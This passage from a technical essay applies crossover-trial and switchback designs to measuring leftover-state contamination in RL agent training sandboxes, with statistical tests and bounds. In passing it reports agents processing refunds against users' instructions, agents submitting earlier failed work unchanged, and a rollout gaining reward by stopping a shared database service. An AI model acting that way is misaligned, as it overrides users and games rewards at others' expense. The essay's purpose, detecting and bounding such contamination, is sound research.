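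With more than two treatments, the order matters in a further way. Suppose four groups simply rotate through four treatments: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Whenever B follows another treatment, that treatment is A, so B receives all of A's carryover. A Williams square, which the statistician E. J. Williams described in 1949, avoids this:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
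| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every treatment appears once in each group and once in each period, and follows each of the others exactly once. Each row of the square after the first moves every letter in the previous row forward by one, with A following D. An even number of treatments needs one square, while an odd number generally needs two.

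Balance reduces the bias in a simple comparison of averages but does not remove it, because no treatment follows itself. Suppose again that A is 2 points better than B, and that only A has carryover, which adds 1 point to the next result. In the rotating design, three of B's four results include A's carryover, so the averages differ by only 1.25. In the Williams square, only one does, so the averages differ by 1.75. To remove the remaining bias, the analyst fits a model with a separate carryover term for each treatment, which is possible because each treatment follows several others.

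Repeating the last treatment removes the bias from the simple averages too. Koner's review includes such a design for three treatments, with the sequences ABCC, BCAA, CABB, ACBB, BACC and CBAA. Each treatment follows every treatment, including itself, twice. All three averages therefore contain the same mixture of carryover, which cancels when the analyst compares them.

These designs work only if carryover behaves as the model assumes. The usual assumption, which Reed states explicitly, is that carryover lasts one period. If some of A's effect lasted two periods in the ABB/BAA design, the third period would contain carryover the model omits. In the example, an extra half-point of carryover two periods after A would lower the treatment estimate from 2 to 1.875 and the carryover estimate from 1 to 0.75. The assumption is reasonable for a drug that fades quickly, but not for a package left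 in a sandbox, which can affect many later episodes.

The model also assumes that a treatment has the same carryover effect whichever treatment follows it. Fleiss and Senn have criticised this as unrealistic, since a drug left over from the previous period may add little when the patient is taking a full dose of it. If carryover in the ABB/BAA design occurred only when the treatment changed, the treatment estimate in the example would be 1.75, which is closer to the true value than the 1.5 from a two-period trial, but adding patients would not remove the remaining error.

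## Whether contamination can be detected during training

A training team can easily detect large carryover by running the same work in fresh and used environments. The comparison works well because sandboxes built from one stored image are nearly identical and an experimenter can make thousands of them. Carryover is harder to detect in a crossover trial, mainly because patients differ so much from one another. Even with sandboxes, detecting an effect of a few percentage points takes thousands of episodes, and a live training run also causes other changes that look like carryover.

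### Mapping the trial onto training

| In a crossover trial | In agent training |
|---|---|
| Patient | One environment instance, such as a sandbox, between hard resets |
| Period | Episode slot, meaning the episode's position in that sandbox's sequence |
| Treatment | The task, or a behaviour that the experimenter scripts |
| Washout | The reset between episodes |
| Outcome | The episode's reward |
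| Period effect | Anything that changes rewards over time whatever came before, such as a better policy or a slower network |

No published study appears to analyse training sandboxes in this way. Existing work mostly does the reverse and applies reinforcement learning to experiments. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) describes a growing literature that uses reinforcement learning's model of states and actions to capture carryover in online experiments. *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to design such experiments so as to reduce the error in their estimates. The tests in this section apply published methods to training in ways that nobody has yet published.

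Identical sandboxes make carryover easier to measure. In the drug-trial example with 12 patients per group, the carryover estimate was nearly five times as uncertain as the treatment estimate. If the subjects did not differ at all, as with identical sandboxes, it would be only twice as uncertain by the same formulas.

The comparison with drug trials is also weaker because agents choose their own actions, whereas researchers decide which drug a patient takes. Suppose agents on a slow machine install a faster tool more often than agents on other machines. Later episodes on that machine also fail more often because it is slow. Comparing episodes that followed an installation with those that did not would wrongly suggest that the installation caused the failures. Experimenters can draw causal conclusions only about what they randomise, such as the task, the type of reset or a scripted behaviour.

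Earlier rewards also change the policy between slots, and a crossover analysis would count this learning as carryover. The experimenter can avoid this by freezing the model's parameters during the test, or by comparing sandboxes that run the same version of the model at the same time but have different histories.

Parallel environments may also affect one another. Jiang and Ding's *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) assumes that one subject's treatments do not affect another subject's outcomes. Sandboxes that share a server or reach each other over the network can violate this assumption. In a live check at Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated sandbox could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic they had blocked, because the service that accepted commands did not authenticate callers. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox.

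### The same solution in fresh and used environments

The simplest test leaves the agent out. Many coding tasks come with a reference solution, a patch that should pass the tests. Its score should not depend on who used the sandbox before. The procedure is:

1. Let ordinary training episodes use a sandbox, then reset it in the usual way.
2. Grade the reference solution there, and separately grade an empty patch, which changes nothing.
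3. At the same time, grade both patches in two fresh sandboxes with the same processor, memory and network settings.
4. Count how often the used sandbox disagrees with a fresh one, and how often the two fresh ones disagree with each other.

Running the reference solution and an empty patch in a used sandbox and in several fresh ones can reveal contamination. If the reference solution passes only in the fresh sandboxes, state left over from an earlier episode may be breaking correct code. If the empty patch passes only in the used sandbox, leftover state may already solve the task. Disagreements between fresh sandboxes show how often results vary for other reasons, such as flaky tests.

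Yan and colleagues run a similar check before training. The reference patch must pass twice and the empty patch must fail twice in fresh sandboxes, and also in reused sandboxes if the job allows reuse. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. It rejected two SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted an empty patch.

The fresh and used sandboxes need matching settings because the settings alone can change a score. When Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches under different processor, memory, network and other conditions, 15 got different verdicts. Blocking outgoing traffic accounted for 11 of these, and processor limits for the other four. Among 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks, the results of 115 depended on the conditions. If fresh sandboxes ran on idle machines and used ones on busy machines, the test could show carryover where there was none.

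Comparing fresh sandboxes with each other also helps interpret a small number of disagreements. In Amazon's reuse experiment, repeated gradings disagreed in 4 of 3,646 comparisons involving a reused sandbox and in none of the 2,103 involving only fresh ones. If four disagreements fell at random among all 5,749 comparisons, all four would involve reused sandboxes about 16% of the time. The evidence for a difference is even weaker because three of the four came from a single faulty sandbox.

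When there are more disagreements, their direction becomes informative. Suppose 12 reference patches fail only in the used sandbox and two fail only in the fresh one. If previous use made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. This calculation treats the 14 tasks as independent, so they should come from different sandboxes.

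A trainer can also run the scoring check just before each episode. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests assistants on series of linked sessions that share a database. In early trials, some agents processed refunds in sessions where the user had told them to wait, and later sessions were scored as successes because the refund was already there. The researchers changed the rule so that an episode succeeds only if the check goes from false to true during that episode. Across 9,940 episodes, they found 22 test sessions in which the check was already true at the start.

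This check catches only leftovers that complete the whole task. The reference-solution test catches more kinds of leftover, but only if they affect grading. A misleading note in the home directory would not change the score of a fixed patch, though it might change what an agent does.

### Planted leftovers as a positive control

If fresh and used sandboxes always give the same results, either the reset works or the test cannot detect its failures. To find out which, the experimenter plants leftovers that should change the score and checks that the test detects them. Biologists call this a positive control. Amazon's planted-leftovers test worked this way.

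A useful set of planted leftovers covers every kind of place where state can survive a reset, and includes some harmless ones. If the harmless ones also change scores, the cause is something other than their content, such as the planting procedure.

If a test includes the agent, it is better to plant leftovers from real attempts than invented ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, had three models attempt coding tasks and saved the state of the environment whenever a model submitted its work as complete but the hidden tests failed. They then gave the same task to five other agents, starting each attempt from either a clean environment or a copy of one of these saved states. The instructions and hidden tests were the same in both cases, and the agent was not told that an earlier attempt had failed.

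The collection contains 198 states from 111 tasks. Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, where the earlier work changes a code repository, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench, where it can change a whole machine. Agents tended to accept the earlier work. In 58.9 to 88.2% of failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents passed most of those tests when they began from a clean environment. In one case, an agent inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's tests and submitted without editing any files.

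These figures overstate typical carryover, because the leftovers came from the same task and the researchers kept only states from failed attempts. The closest case in training is a group of rollouts that run one after another in the same sandbox. There, `git reset` and `git clean` would remove most of the DeepSWE leftovers, which are edits to a repository. Some of the Terminal-Bench states include installed software and running virtual machines, which the two commands would leave in place.

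The experiment also shows a limit of checking the score before an episode starts. All 198 states fail the hidden tests, so the check would flag none of them.

### A frozen policy on randomised task orders

To measure carryover from ordinary episodes, the experimenter can run the agent itself while keeping its parameters fixed:

1. Save one version of the model and stop all updates.
2. Give each sandbox its own random order of tasks.
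3. Before each episode, make a random choice between a hard reset and the usual reset, for example a hard reset with probability 1/8.
4. Run all the sandboxes over the same hours on the same kind of machine.
5. Compare the rewards of episodes that followed a hard reset with those that followed the usual one, and then compare episodes according to which task came before.

Randomly choosing which episodes start with a hard reset is like randomising which patients get a washout period between treatments. The difference in average reward between episodes that start with a hard reset and those that start with the usual one estimates the effect of everything the usual reset leaves behind, without any model of how long it lasts. If one episode in eight starts with a hard reset, each sandbox runs eight episodes on average between rebuilds, so leftovers have time to build up.

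Randomising task order does not by itself remove carryover. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) notes that researchers who vary the order usually rely on carryover being symmetric. Randomisation does make carryover measurable if the design includes the right sequences. Jiang and Ding prove that, without further assumptions, there is no unbiased linear estimator of carryover when the only orders are AB and BA, but there is one in Balaam's design, which adds AA and BB. Some sandboxes should therefore run the same task twice in a row, so that the experimenter can compare task B after A with task B after B.

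With many tasks, a regression can combine all these comparisons. For the episode in slot k of sandbox i, where slots count from the last hard reset, let

$$R_{ik}=\mu+\alpha_{j(i,k)}+\pi_k+\lambda_{j(i,k-1)}+u_i+e_{ik}$$

Here j(i, k) is the task in that slot and j(i, k − 1) is the task before it. One task serves as the reference, with α and λ both set to zero. The other terms mean:

- μ is the expected reward for the reference task in the first slot after a hard reset.
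- α compares a task's expected reward with that of the reference task, in the same slot and after the same predecessor.
- π_k is the change from the first slot to slot k when the reference task came before.
- λ is how much a task changes the reward of whatever comes next, compared with the reference task. It is zero in the first slot, which has no predecessor.
- u_i is a lasting difference between sandboxes, such as a slow host machine.
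- e_ik is everything else, including the agent's random choices.

If all the λ terms are equal, the regression shows no differential carryover, but the sandboxes could still be badly contaminated. If every task leaves the same amount of clutter, its effect goes entirely into π. The randomised hard reset detects this uniform carryover, while the λ terms help trace differences to particular tasks.

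Jiang and Ding use regression to calculate estimates without assuming that it describes how outcomes arise. They show that a standard robust formula gives valid or conservative margins of error even when the regression model is wrong, provided the experimenter assigned the sequences at random and the design can identify the effects in question. The calculation should treat each sandbox's whole sequence as one unit, because episodes in the same sandbox are related.

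A single λ for each task can hide a large effect on one successor. Suppose there are 50 tasks, and a package left by task A raises task B's pass rate by 40 percentage points but affects no other task. Averaged over all successors, A's effect is only 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 31,000 episodes that follow A. A dozen or so episodes of B that follow A could reveal the effect. But testing all 2,500 ordered pairs of tasks at the 5% level would produce about 125 false alarms even if nothing carried over.

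A compromise is to group tasks that share software, such as the same programming language or database, and estimate carryover within and between groups. Clinical researchers have a similar problem when carryover differs between types of patient. *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026) uses simulations to compare models with separate carryover terms for subgroups to simpler models without them.

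### A randomisation test for a shared system

If many sandboxes share one server, a sandbox with a clean history can still be affected by what the others have done. Online marketplaces have a similar problem. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing rule. If only some drivers get the rule, their behaviour affects the others, so the company runs a switchback experiment, in which the whole city alternates between the old and new rules. Carryover is a concern here too, because drivers may still be responding to the previous rule after a switch.

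Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, provide a test for how long such carryover lasts. It requires the following:

- The experimenter fixes the times of possible switches in advance and then assigns each block of time by an independent random draw with known probabilities.
- Outcomes do not depend on future assignments. Agents that could read the schedule might violate this.
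- The experimenter chooses the proposed duration of carryover, m, before starting.

The test needs no assumption about the distribution of outcomes, and it allows for trends over time.

To apply it to training, suppose a team wants to know whether writing records to a shared database affects later episodes. In each round, every sandbox runs one episode with a frozen model, and the outcome is the average reward for the round. There are 40 blocks of ten rounds. For each block, a fair coin decides whether a script writes extra records during the block. With m set to 2, the test works like this:

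1. Pair the blocks in order, so that blocks 1 and 2 form a pair, then blocks 3 and 4, and so on. (If m were longer than a block, the experimenter would first join adjacent blocks into longer sections.)
2. In the later block of each pair, discard the first two rounds and average the other eight. The discarded rounds are a burn-in.
3. Compare these averages according to whether the script was on or off in the earlier block of the pair.
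4. Keep all the outcomes and the later blocks' assignments as they were. Redraw the coins for the earlier blocks and recalculate the comparison. Repeat this many times (999 in Liu and Zhong's simulations).
5. The p-value is the proportion of results at least as large as the real one, counting the real one among them.

If nothing lasts longer than two rounds, the coins for the earlier blocks could not have affected the averages. The real coins should then look like any other draw. For n pairs, one suitable comparison is

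$$T_m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{Z_i\,\bar Y_i}{p}-\frac{(1-Z_i)\,\bar Y_i}{1-p}\right]$$

where Z_i is 1 if the script was on in the earlier block of pair i and 0 if it was off, Ȳ_i is the average from the later block, and p is the probability that the script is on.

Liu and Zhong suggest testing several carryover durations, from shortest to longest, and stopping at the first one the test does not reject. If the test rejects zero, two and five rounds but not eight, the team can be 95% confident that carryover lasts more than five rounds, but it can't conclude that carryover ends by the eighth.

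The number of coin flips limits the test more than the number of episodes does. With 64 sandboxes, this experiment would include 25,600 episodes but only 20 pairs. With five pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, and with four pairs the test could never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If the sandboxes do not affect one another, flipping a separate coin for each sandbox would give 1,280 pairs from the same number of episodes.

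The test can also miss the most persistent leftovers. Liu and Zhong found in simulations that it worked best when the carryover came just after the proposed duration, and less well when it came later. Permanent leftovers are harder to detect, because records that nobody deletes remain in every later block, regardless of later coin flips. After five blocks, the chance that the script has never been on is 1/32, so nearly all later comparisons would be between two contaminated periods. Restoring the database from a stored copy before each pair would fix this, because records could then be present only if the script had been on within that pair.

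The test works only if the model stays frozen throughout, because during live training a lasting effect could lie in either the database or what the model had learned.

### Period effects in training

A sandbox is used later in training than it was fresh, so any change over time can resemble carryover. The most obvious change is that the policy improves. Suppose the pass rate rises by one percentage point per round, and the trainer rebuilds all the sandboxes together every eight rounds. The pass rate in the eighth round after a rebuild will then be seven percentage points higher than in the first, even if nothing carries over. If leftovers lower the pass rate while the policy improves, the two effects may cancel and the log will look normal.

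Machine load also changes over time, and a busy processor can push an agent past its time limit. Anthropic has noticed anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day. More generous limits make scores less sensitive to load. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose time, processor and memory settings that did not affect the results. The new version produced fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one.

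In an infrastructure experiment at Amazon, Yan and colleagues started 1,000 sandboxes spread across many machines, waited three minutes, and then started another 1,000 with the default placement. None of the spread-out sandboxes failed its first attempt to get a network address, compared with 254 in the default batch. But the researchers ran the two arrangements only once and in one order, and they note that conditions on the cluster may have changed in between. A crossover design would also have included a run in the reverse order, to help separate the effect of placement from changes over time.

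Resets can cause a period effect even when they work perfectly. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies simulated robots that train in thousands of environments at once. To update the policy often, a trainer may run each environment for only a few steps between updates, although an episode lasts 100 steps or more. If all the environments start together, some updates use only the beginnings of episodes, later ones only the middles, and still later ones only the ends, until every environment resets and the cycle repeats. With 200-step episodes and an update every five steps, the learner returns to the same part of the task only once every 40 updates, and may forget what it learned there before then.

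Their remedy is to start the environments at different points in the episode, so that every update includes a mixture of early, middle and late steps. They compared the two methods on a task in which a robot stacks one cube on another, with 100 steps per episode:

| Steps between updates | Steps to 75% success, synchronised → staggered | Final reward, synchronised → staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.8 → 16.2 million | 0.62 → 0.74 |
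| 16 | 18.5 → 17.2 million | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| 32 | 24.1 → 23.2 million | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| 100 | 49.6 → 49.6 million | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Staggering made a large difference only when updates were very frequent. With 100 steps between updates, every update already covers a whole episode, so there is no cycle for staggering to break. On a humanoid walking task, staggering gave no clear advantage. Bharthulwar and colleagues suggest that the robots fall at unpredictable times, which puts their episodes out of sync even without staggering.

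None of this is carryover, because each episode's results are unaffected by the episode before it. Coding agents that finish an episode before each update would not have this cycle either. But staggering also helps detect carryover. If a trainer hard-resets every sandbox at the same time, sandbox age and date always change together, and no analysis can fully separate their effects. If the trainer hard-resets one-eighth of the sandboxes in each round, sandboxes of every age run the same version of the model under similar load. The experimenter can then add a term for each round to the regression, so that π measures the effect of sandbox age and the new term accounts for changes in the policy and the machines. The random hard resets in the frozen-policy test stagger the sandboxes automatically.

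### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose half the episodes start in fresh sandboxes and half in used ones, and the pass rate p is near 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

episodes, which gives:

| Difference in pass rate | Episodes per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
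| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 3 percentage points | 4,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,000 |

About 100 episodes per arm would therefore be enough to detect a drop as large as the smallest one Li and colleagues found. Detecting a three-point effect would take 8,800 episodes in total. Amazon's production runs created an average of about 26,000 sandboxes each, or roughly 13,000 episodes if each episode used one sandbox for the agent and another for grading. The three-point test would be about two-thirds the size of such a run.

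The design can raise or lower these numbers. If each used sandbox hosts eight episodes and their results have a correlation of 0.05 after allowing for the task, the 4,400 becomes about 5,900. Comparing fresh and used sandboxes on the same tasks reduces the number of episodes needed, because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 20% and the other half 80%, this comparison needs only about 2,800 episodes per arm.

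Comparing one evaluation run in fresh sandboxes with one in used sandboxes cannot reliably detect a small effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a gap of three points would often arise by chance.

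Rare leftovers are easier to find by inspecting sandboxes than by comparing rewards. In the earlier case, one sandbox in fifty holds an old solution file. If agents always find the file and it raises their chance of passing from 0.2 to 1, the average pass rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points, and detecting that rise takes about 10,000 episodes per arm. Searching 149 randomly chosen sandboxes would find at least one such file 95% of the time. But a search works only if someone knows what to look for, while comparing rewards can reveal leftovers that nobody has thought of.

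### Acting on a test that finds nothing

A team that tests for carryover and keeps its lightweight reset if the result is not significant repeats the mistake that Peter Freeman identified in the two-stage procedure for drug trials. Suppose leftover state changes the pass rate by three points and the team runs 400 episodes per arm. The test would be significant only about 14% of the time, so the team would keep the faulty reset about 86% of the time. A significant result would require a measured difference of about seven points or more, so a team that got one would believe the problem was at least twice as large as it is.

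Liu and Zhong likewise warn that their test may fail to reject a duration because it lacks power, so a failure to reject does not establish that the burn-in is long enough. They also advise against using the same outcomes both to choose the burn-in and to test the treatment. Doing so gave false positives only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time in their simulations, but they have no proof that the rate would stay that low in general.

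Yan and colleagues are similarly cautious about an inconclusive result of their own. They detected no effect of prepared sandboxes on the steady speed of training, but their experiment could reliably have detected only changes of about 39 seconds per step (24%) or more, so they call the result "not evidence of equivalence".

As in drug trials, the choice of reset should therefore depend mainly on what an episode can change and what the reset is known to restore. A team that also tests for contamination should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and report the range of effects consistent with the data along with the p-value. With 400 episodes per arm and no measured difference, that range still runs from about seven percentage points worse to seven better.

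## Whether contamination can be bounded when it cannot be removed

A team that cannot rule out contamination can still bound how much it distorts training. If 98% of used sandboxes match new ones in every way that matters, and rewards run from 0 to 1, leftover state can change the average reward by at most 0.02. The inequalities and experimental designs behind such bounds are published, but applying them to leftover state is new.

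### The distance between clean and used environments

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If P is the distribution of clean starting states and Q the distribution of used ones, then

$$d(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If one in fifty used sandboxes holds an old solution file and the rest match new sandboxes, the distance is 0.02.

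Let V(z) be the current policy's expected reward from starting state z. Then

$$\big|E_Q[V]-E_P[V]\big|\le (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\;d(P,Q)$$

To see why, suppose we draw a clean state and a used one together so that they agree as often as possible. They differ with probability d(P, Q). The expected reward is the same when they agree and differs by at most the range of the reward when they don't.

*Vision-EKIPL* (2025), a paper on visual reasoning, gives a version of this inequality in which the error is at most twice the largest absolute value times the distance. Subtracting 0.5 from rewards that run from 0 to 1 halves their largest absolute value, which removes the factor of two. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) bounds the same kind of error by comparing whole sequences of actions and rewards, but with leftover state, comparing the starting states is enough. *FERPO* (2026),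 which studies policy updates, shows that one step under the same policy and dynamics cannot increase the distance between two state distributions.

The bound is useless if the comparison counts every difference between states. Every used sandbox may hold a log file that no new one has, which makes the distance 1. The team therefore has to treat two states as the same when the difference between them cannot affect the agent or the tests. Identifying such differences requires judgement about the software rather than measurement.

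The bound is also often loose. In the earlier example, a package is present in half of all sandboxes and raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.6, so the distance is 0.5 but the average reward changes by only 0.2. If a team knew that leftovers could change the pass rate by at most 0.4, it could use 0.4 in place of the full range, and the bound would equal the actual change of 0.2.

Training compares behaviours, and contamination can shift the difference between two expected rewards by up to 2d, twice the limit for a single expected reward, because the difference can range from −1 to 1. If the distance d is 0.02, leftovers cannot reverse the ranking of two behaviours whose expected rewards differ by more than 0.04 on a clean machine. Searching for old solution files lowers expected reward by only 0.01 on a clean machine, and in the earlier example leftovers did make searching look better. Skipping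 an installation lowers it by 0.5, so at least a quarter of the starting states would have to be contaminated before skipping could look better.

### The matching bound for the gradient

The same argument applies to the update. Let s be the direction that makes an episode's actions more likely, as before, and let S be the largest average length of s from any starting state. If J_P and J_Q are the expected rewards under clean and used starts, then

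$$\big\|\nabla J_Q-\nabla J_P\big\|\le (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\;S\;d(P,Q)$$

This bound holds because subtracting the midpoint of the reward range does not change the average gradient. For each starting state, the gradient is then at most half the range times S, and moving from P to Q contributes a factor of 2d. The bound requires freshly sampled actions, a baseline that does not depend on the rollout's own actions, and no division by the group's standard deviation.

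S grows more slowly than the episode length. The contributions of different tokens are uncorrelated, because each averages to zero given everything before it. If no single token's contribution is longer than L, then S is at most L√T for an episode of T tokens, or 100L for 10,000 tokens.

A small absolute error can still make up most of the update. If the policy never solves a task from a clean start, the correct gradient is zero, so contaminated sandboxes supply all of the signal even if they are only 2% of the total. The error also tends to point in the same direction in every update while the same leftovers persist, so it accumulates instead of averaging out as sampling noise does.

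### Leftovers that fade

Suppose an episode lowers the next one's chance of success by 0.10, and each reset removes half of whatever remains. The losses in later episodes are 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.20. With a hard reset after every four episodes, the first episode of a cycle can harm only three others, so the total loss it causes is at most 0.175. The second causes a loss of 0.15, the third 0.10 and the fourth none, for an average of 0.106 per episode.

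In general, if the immediate loss is h, a share ρ survives each reset, and a hard reset follows every n episodes, the episode in position k causes a later loss of

$$h\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{\,n-k-1})=h\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,n-k}}{1-\rho}$$

Hard resets matter much more when carryover fades slowly. If each ordinary reset removes only 5% of the damage, one episode reduces successes in later episodes by a total of 2.0. A hard reset every four episodes cuts that loss to an average of 0.145 per episode.

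### How often to rebuild

Frequent rebuilding takes less time when the machine already has the image stored. Yan and colleagues found that creating a grading sandbox took a median of 4.1 seconds with a stored image and 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download it first. The next table combines these times with half a second for each check between hard resets. Its losses are hypothetical, calculated as if every episode did damage that the check missed.

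| Episodes per hard reset | Reset time per episode, image downloaded | Reset time per episode, image stored | Average later loss if half survives | Average later loss if 95% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 s | 4.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.0 s | 2.3 s | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 4.7 s | 1.4 s | 0.106 | 0.145 |
| 8 | 2.6 s | 1.0 s | 0.150 | 0.317 |
| No hard resets | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.200 | 2.000 |

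If only one episode in fifty does damage, all the losses are fifty times smaller. The figure of 2.0 makes sense only when damage is rare, because a pass rate cannot fall below zero.

For damage that lasts until the next hard reset, a simple formula gives the best interval. Let C be the cost of a hard reset, measured in episodes, and q the share of episodes that do damage. The cost per episode is C/n + qh(n − 1)/2, which is lowest near

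$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{qh}}$$

With 15-minute episodes, damage of 0.10 from one episode in fifty, and a 17.4-second reset, the best interval between resets is four episodes if one lost success matters as much as one wasted episode. If the image is already stored, the reset is faster and the best interval is two. A wrong reward may well do more harm than a wasted episode, since it also teaches the wrong lesson. If it does ten times as much harm, rebuilding after every episode is best, even with the slower reset. *DeltaBox* rolls back in milliseconds, so there is no reason to wait several episodes between rollbacks, although its rollback covers less than a new sandbox does.

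A trainer can also do a hard reset when something goes wrong instead of on a schedule. Eysenbach and colleagues wait until their robot's reset policy has failed a set number of times. A higher limit saves hard resets, but a robot that is truly stuck goes more episodes without learning anything. They advise setting the limit according to how much effort a hard reset takes. Preventing the damage can take even less effort than repairing it. In a small grid world, making the agent turn back from riskier moves cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning.

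### Switchback designs for shared systems

Some systems cannot be rebuilt between episodes because many agents use them at once. Suppose a team wants to know how much the pass rate would rise if it always used a new cleanup procedure on a shared server. It can alternate between the old and new procedures while the model stays frozen, but what each procedure leaves behind affects the rounds after a switch. Switchback theory covers how to use such a schedule to estimate the difference between always using the new procedure and always using the old one.

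Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts at most m rounds, that the experimenter knows m, and that outcomes are bounded and do not depend on future assignments. Their estimator uses a round only if the setting was the same in that round and the m rounds before it. The schedule that performs best in the worst case flips a fair coin to choose the setting every m rounds, except that the first and last blocks last 2m rounds. For 12 rounds and m = 2, the coin flips come before rounds 1, 5, 7 and 9.

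Their simulations show what happens when m is wrong. The true carryover lasted two rounds and the true effect was 3:

| Assumed carryover | Average estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 rounds | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 rounds | 3.0 | 11.9 |

A team that is unsure how long carryover lasts should assume a longer duration. Assuming too long a duration makes the estimate noisier, but assuming one that is too short loses a third of the effect and gives a result that looks more precise than the correct one.

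Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, replace the fixed limit with the assumption that the total variation distance between any two histories shrinks each round to at most exp(−1/t_mix) of its previous value, where t_mix is the mixing time. Carryover may never end completely, but it has to fade at least that fast. If half of it survives each round, t_mix is about 1.44 rounds.

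Under this assumption, a standard switchback's error shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. Longer blocks reduce the bias from carryover, because fewer rounds come soon after a switch, but they mean fewer coin flips, which increases the variance. The best compromise is a block length that grows as T^(1/3). Without carryover, the error could shrink as T^(−1/2).

Discarding a burn-in after each possible switch nearly restores the faster rate, up to a factor that depends on log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million cuts the standard design's error to about 1/10 of its earlier value and the burn-in design's to about 1/22. This improvement holds only if the treatment effect is about the same in the discarded rounds as in the others. If the effect differs, Hu and Wager provide a corrected estimator that reaches the same rate. It keeps the early rounds of a block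 if the coin flip left the setting unchanged, and gives them about twice the weight.

All these schedules allow switches only at fixed times. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, instead draws the length of each run at random. Like Bojinov and colleagues, Hu assumes that carryover has a known maximum length m and that outcomes are bounded. The chance of switching is low until a run has lasted about m and much higher after that. If carryover lasts four rounds, about one run in eight ends within those four rounds, and the rest last another 4.6 rounds on average.

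This cuts the worst-case squared error by at least 32% compared with flipping a coin for each fixed block, so the same accuracy takes about a third less time. Hu also shows that strict alternation between fixed blocks can fail completely. If outcomes follow the same cycle as the schedule, the error may persist however long the experiment lasts. A team that switched procedures every 12 hours could mistake the difference between busy days and quiet nights for an effect of the procedure.

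### Unscored episodes after a change

In training, a burn-in is a number of episodes that the agent runs after a change, such as a new cleanup procedure, a different family of tasks, or the end of an outage. The trainer leaves these episodes out of both the update and the group mean.

Hu and Wager give a bound on the remaining bias. For rewards between 0 and 1, with half the carryover surviving each episode, blocks of l episodes and b of them unscored, it comes to

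$$\text{bias}\le\frac{4\cdot 2^{-b}}{l-b}$$

plus a negligible term for the chance that every coin flip comes out the same. With blocks of ten and no burn-in, the bound is 0.4. With five unscored episodes, it falls to 0.025, at the cost of half the data. Their recommended length, (t_mix/2) log T, also gives five for an experiment of 1,000 episodes, much like the five half-lives that drug trials often use. If 95% of the carryover survived each episode, the same formula would give 67.

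Burn-in is a poor substitute for a hard reset where one is available. Five unscored 15-minute episodes take 75 minutes, while starting a new sandbox takes seconds. Unscored episodes also leave their own traces, so the environment settles into the state that the current policy and reset normally produce, which may be far from clean. Burn-in therefore suits a team that trains without resets and wants to measure steady performance, but not a team whose agent will work on new machines.

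As with the randomisation test, the model must stay frozen, because no burn-in removes what it has learned.

### Separate environments within a comparison group

When rollouts in a group share an environment, the group baseline rewards a rollout for harming the others. Giving each rollout its own environment removes this incentive. Once the starting states are fixed, no action in one rollout can change another's reward, so the terms that rewarded damage average to zero. For the agent that stops the database service, the shortcut then raises its advantage by 0.0875 instead of 0.125. The agent still gains from the shortcut and has no reason to restart the service, but it no longer gains from harming the other rollouts.

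Separation can reuse old sandboxes, as long as no two members of a group ever use the same one. Even imperfect separation limits the problem. If one rollout's behaviour can change the distribution of what any other member encounters by a distance of at most η, harming the others can raise its advantage by at most η(G − 1)/G in a group of G rollouts. For a group of eight and η = 0.01, that is less than 0.009. Unlike context swapping, separation never puts a learner's used environment into the episode of another learner it is compared with.

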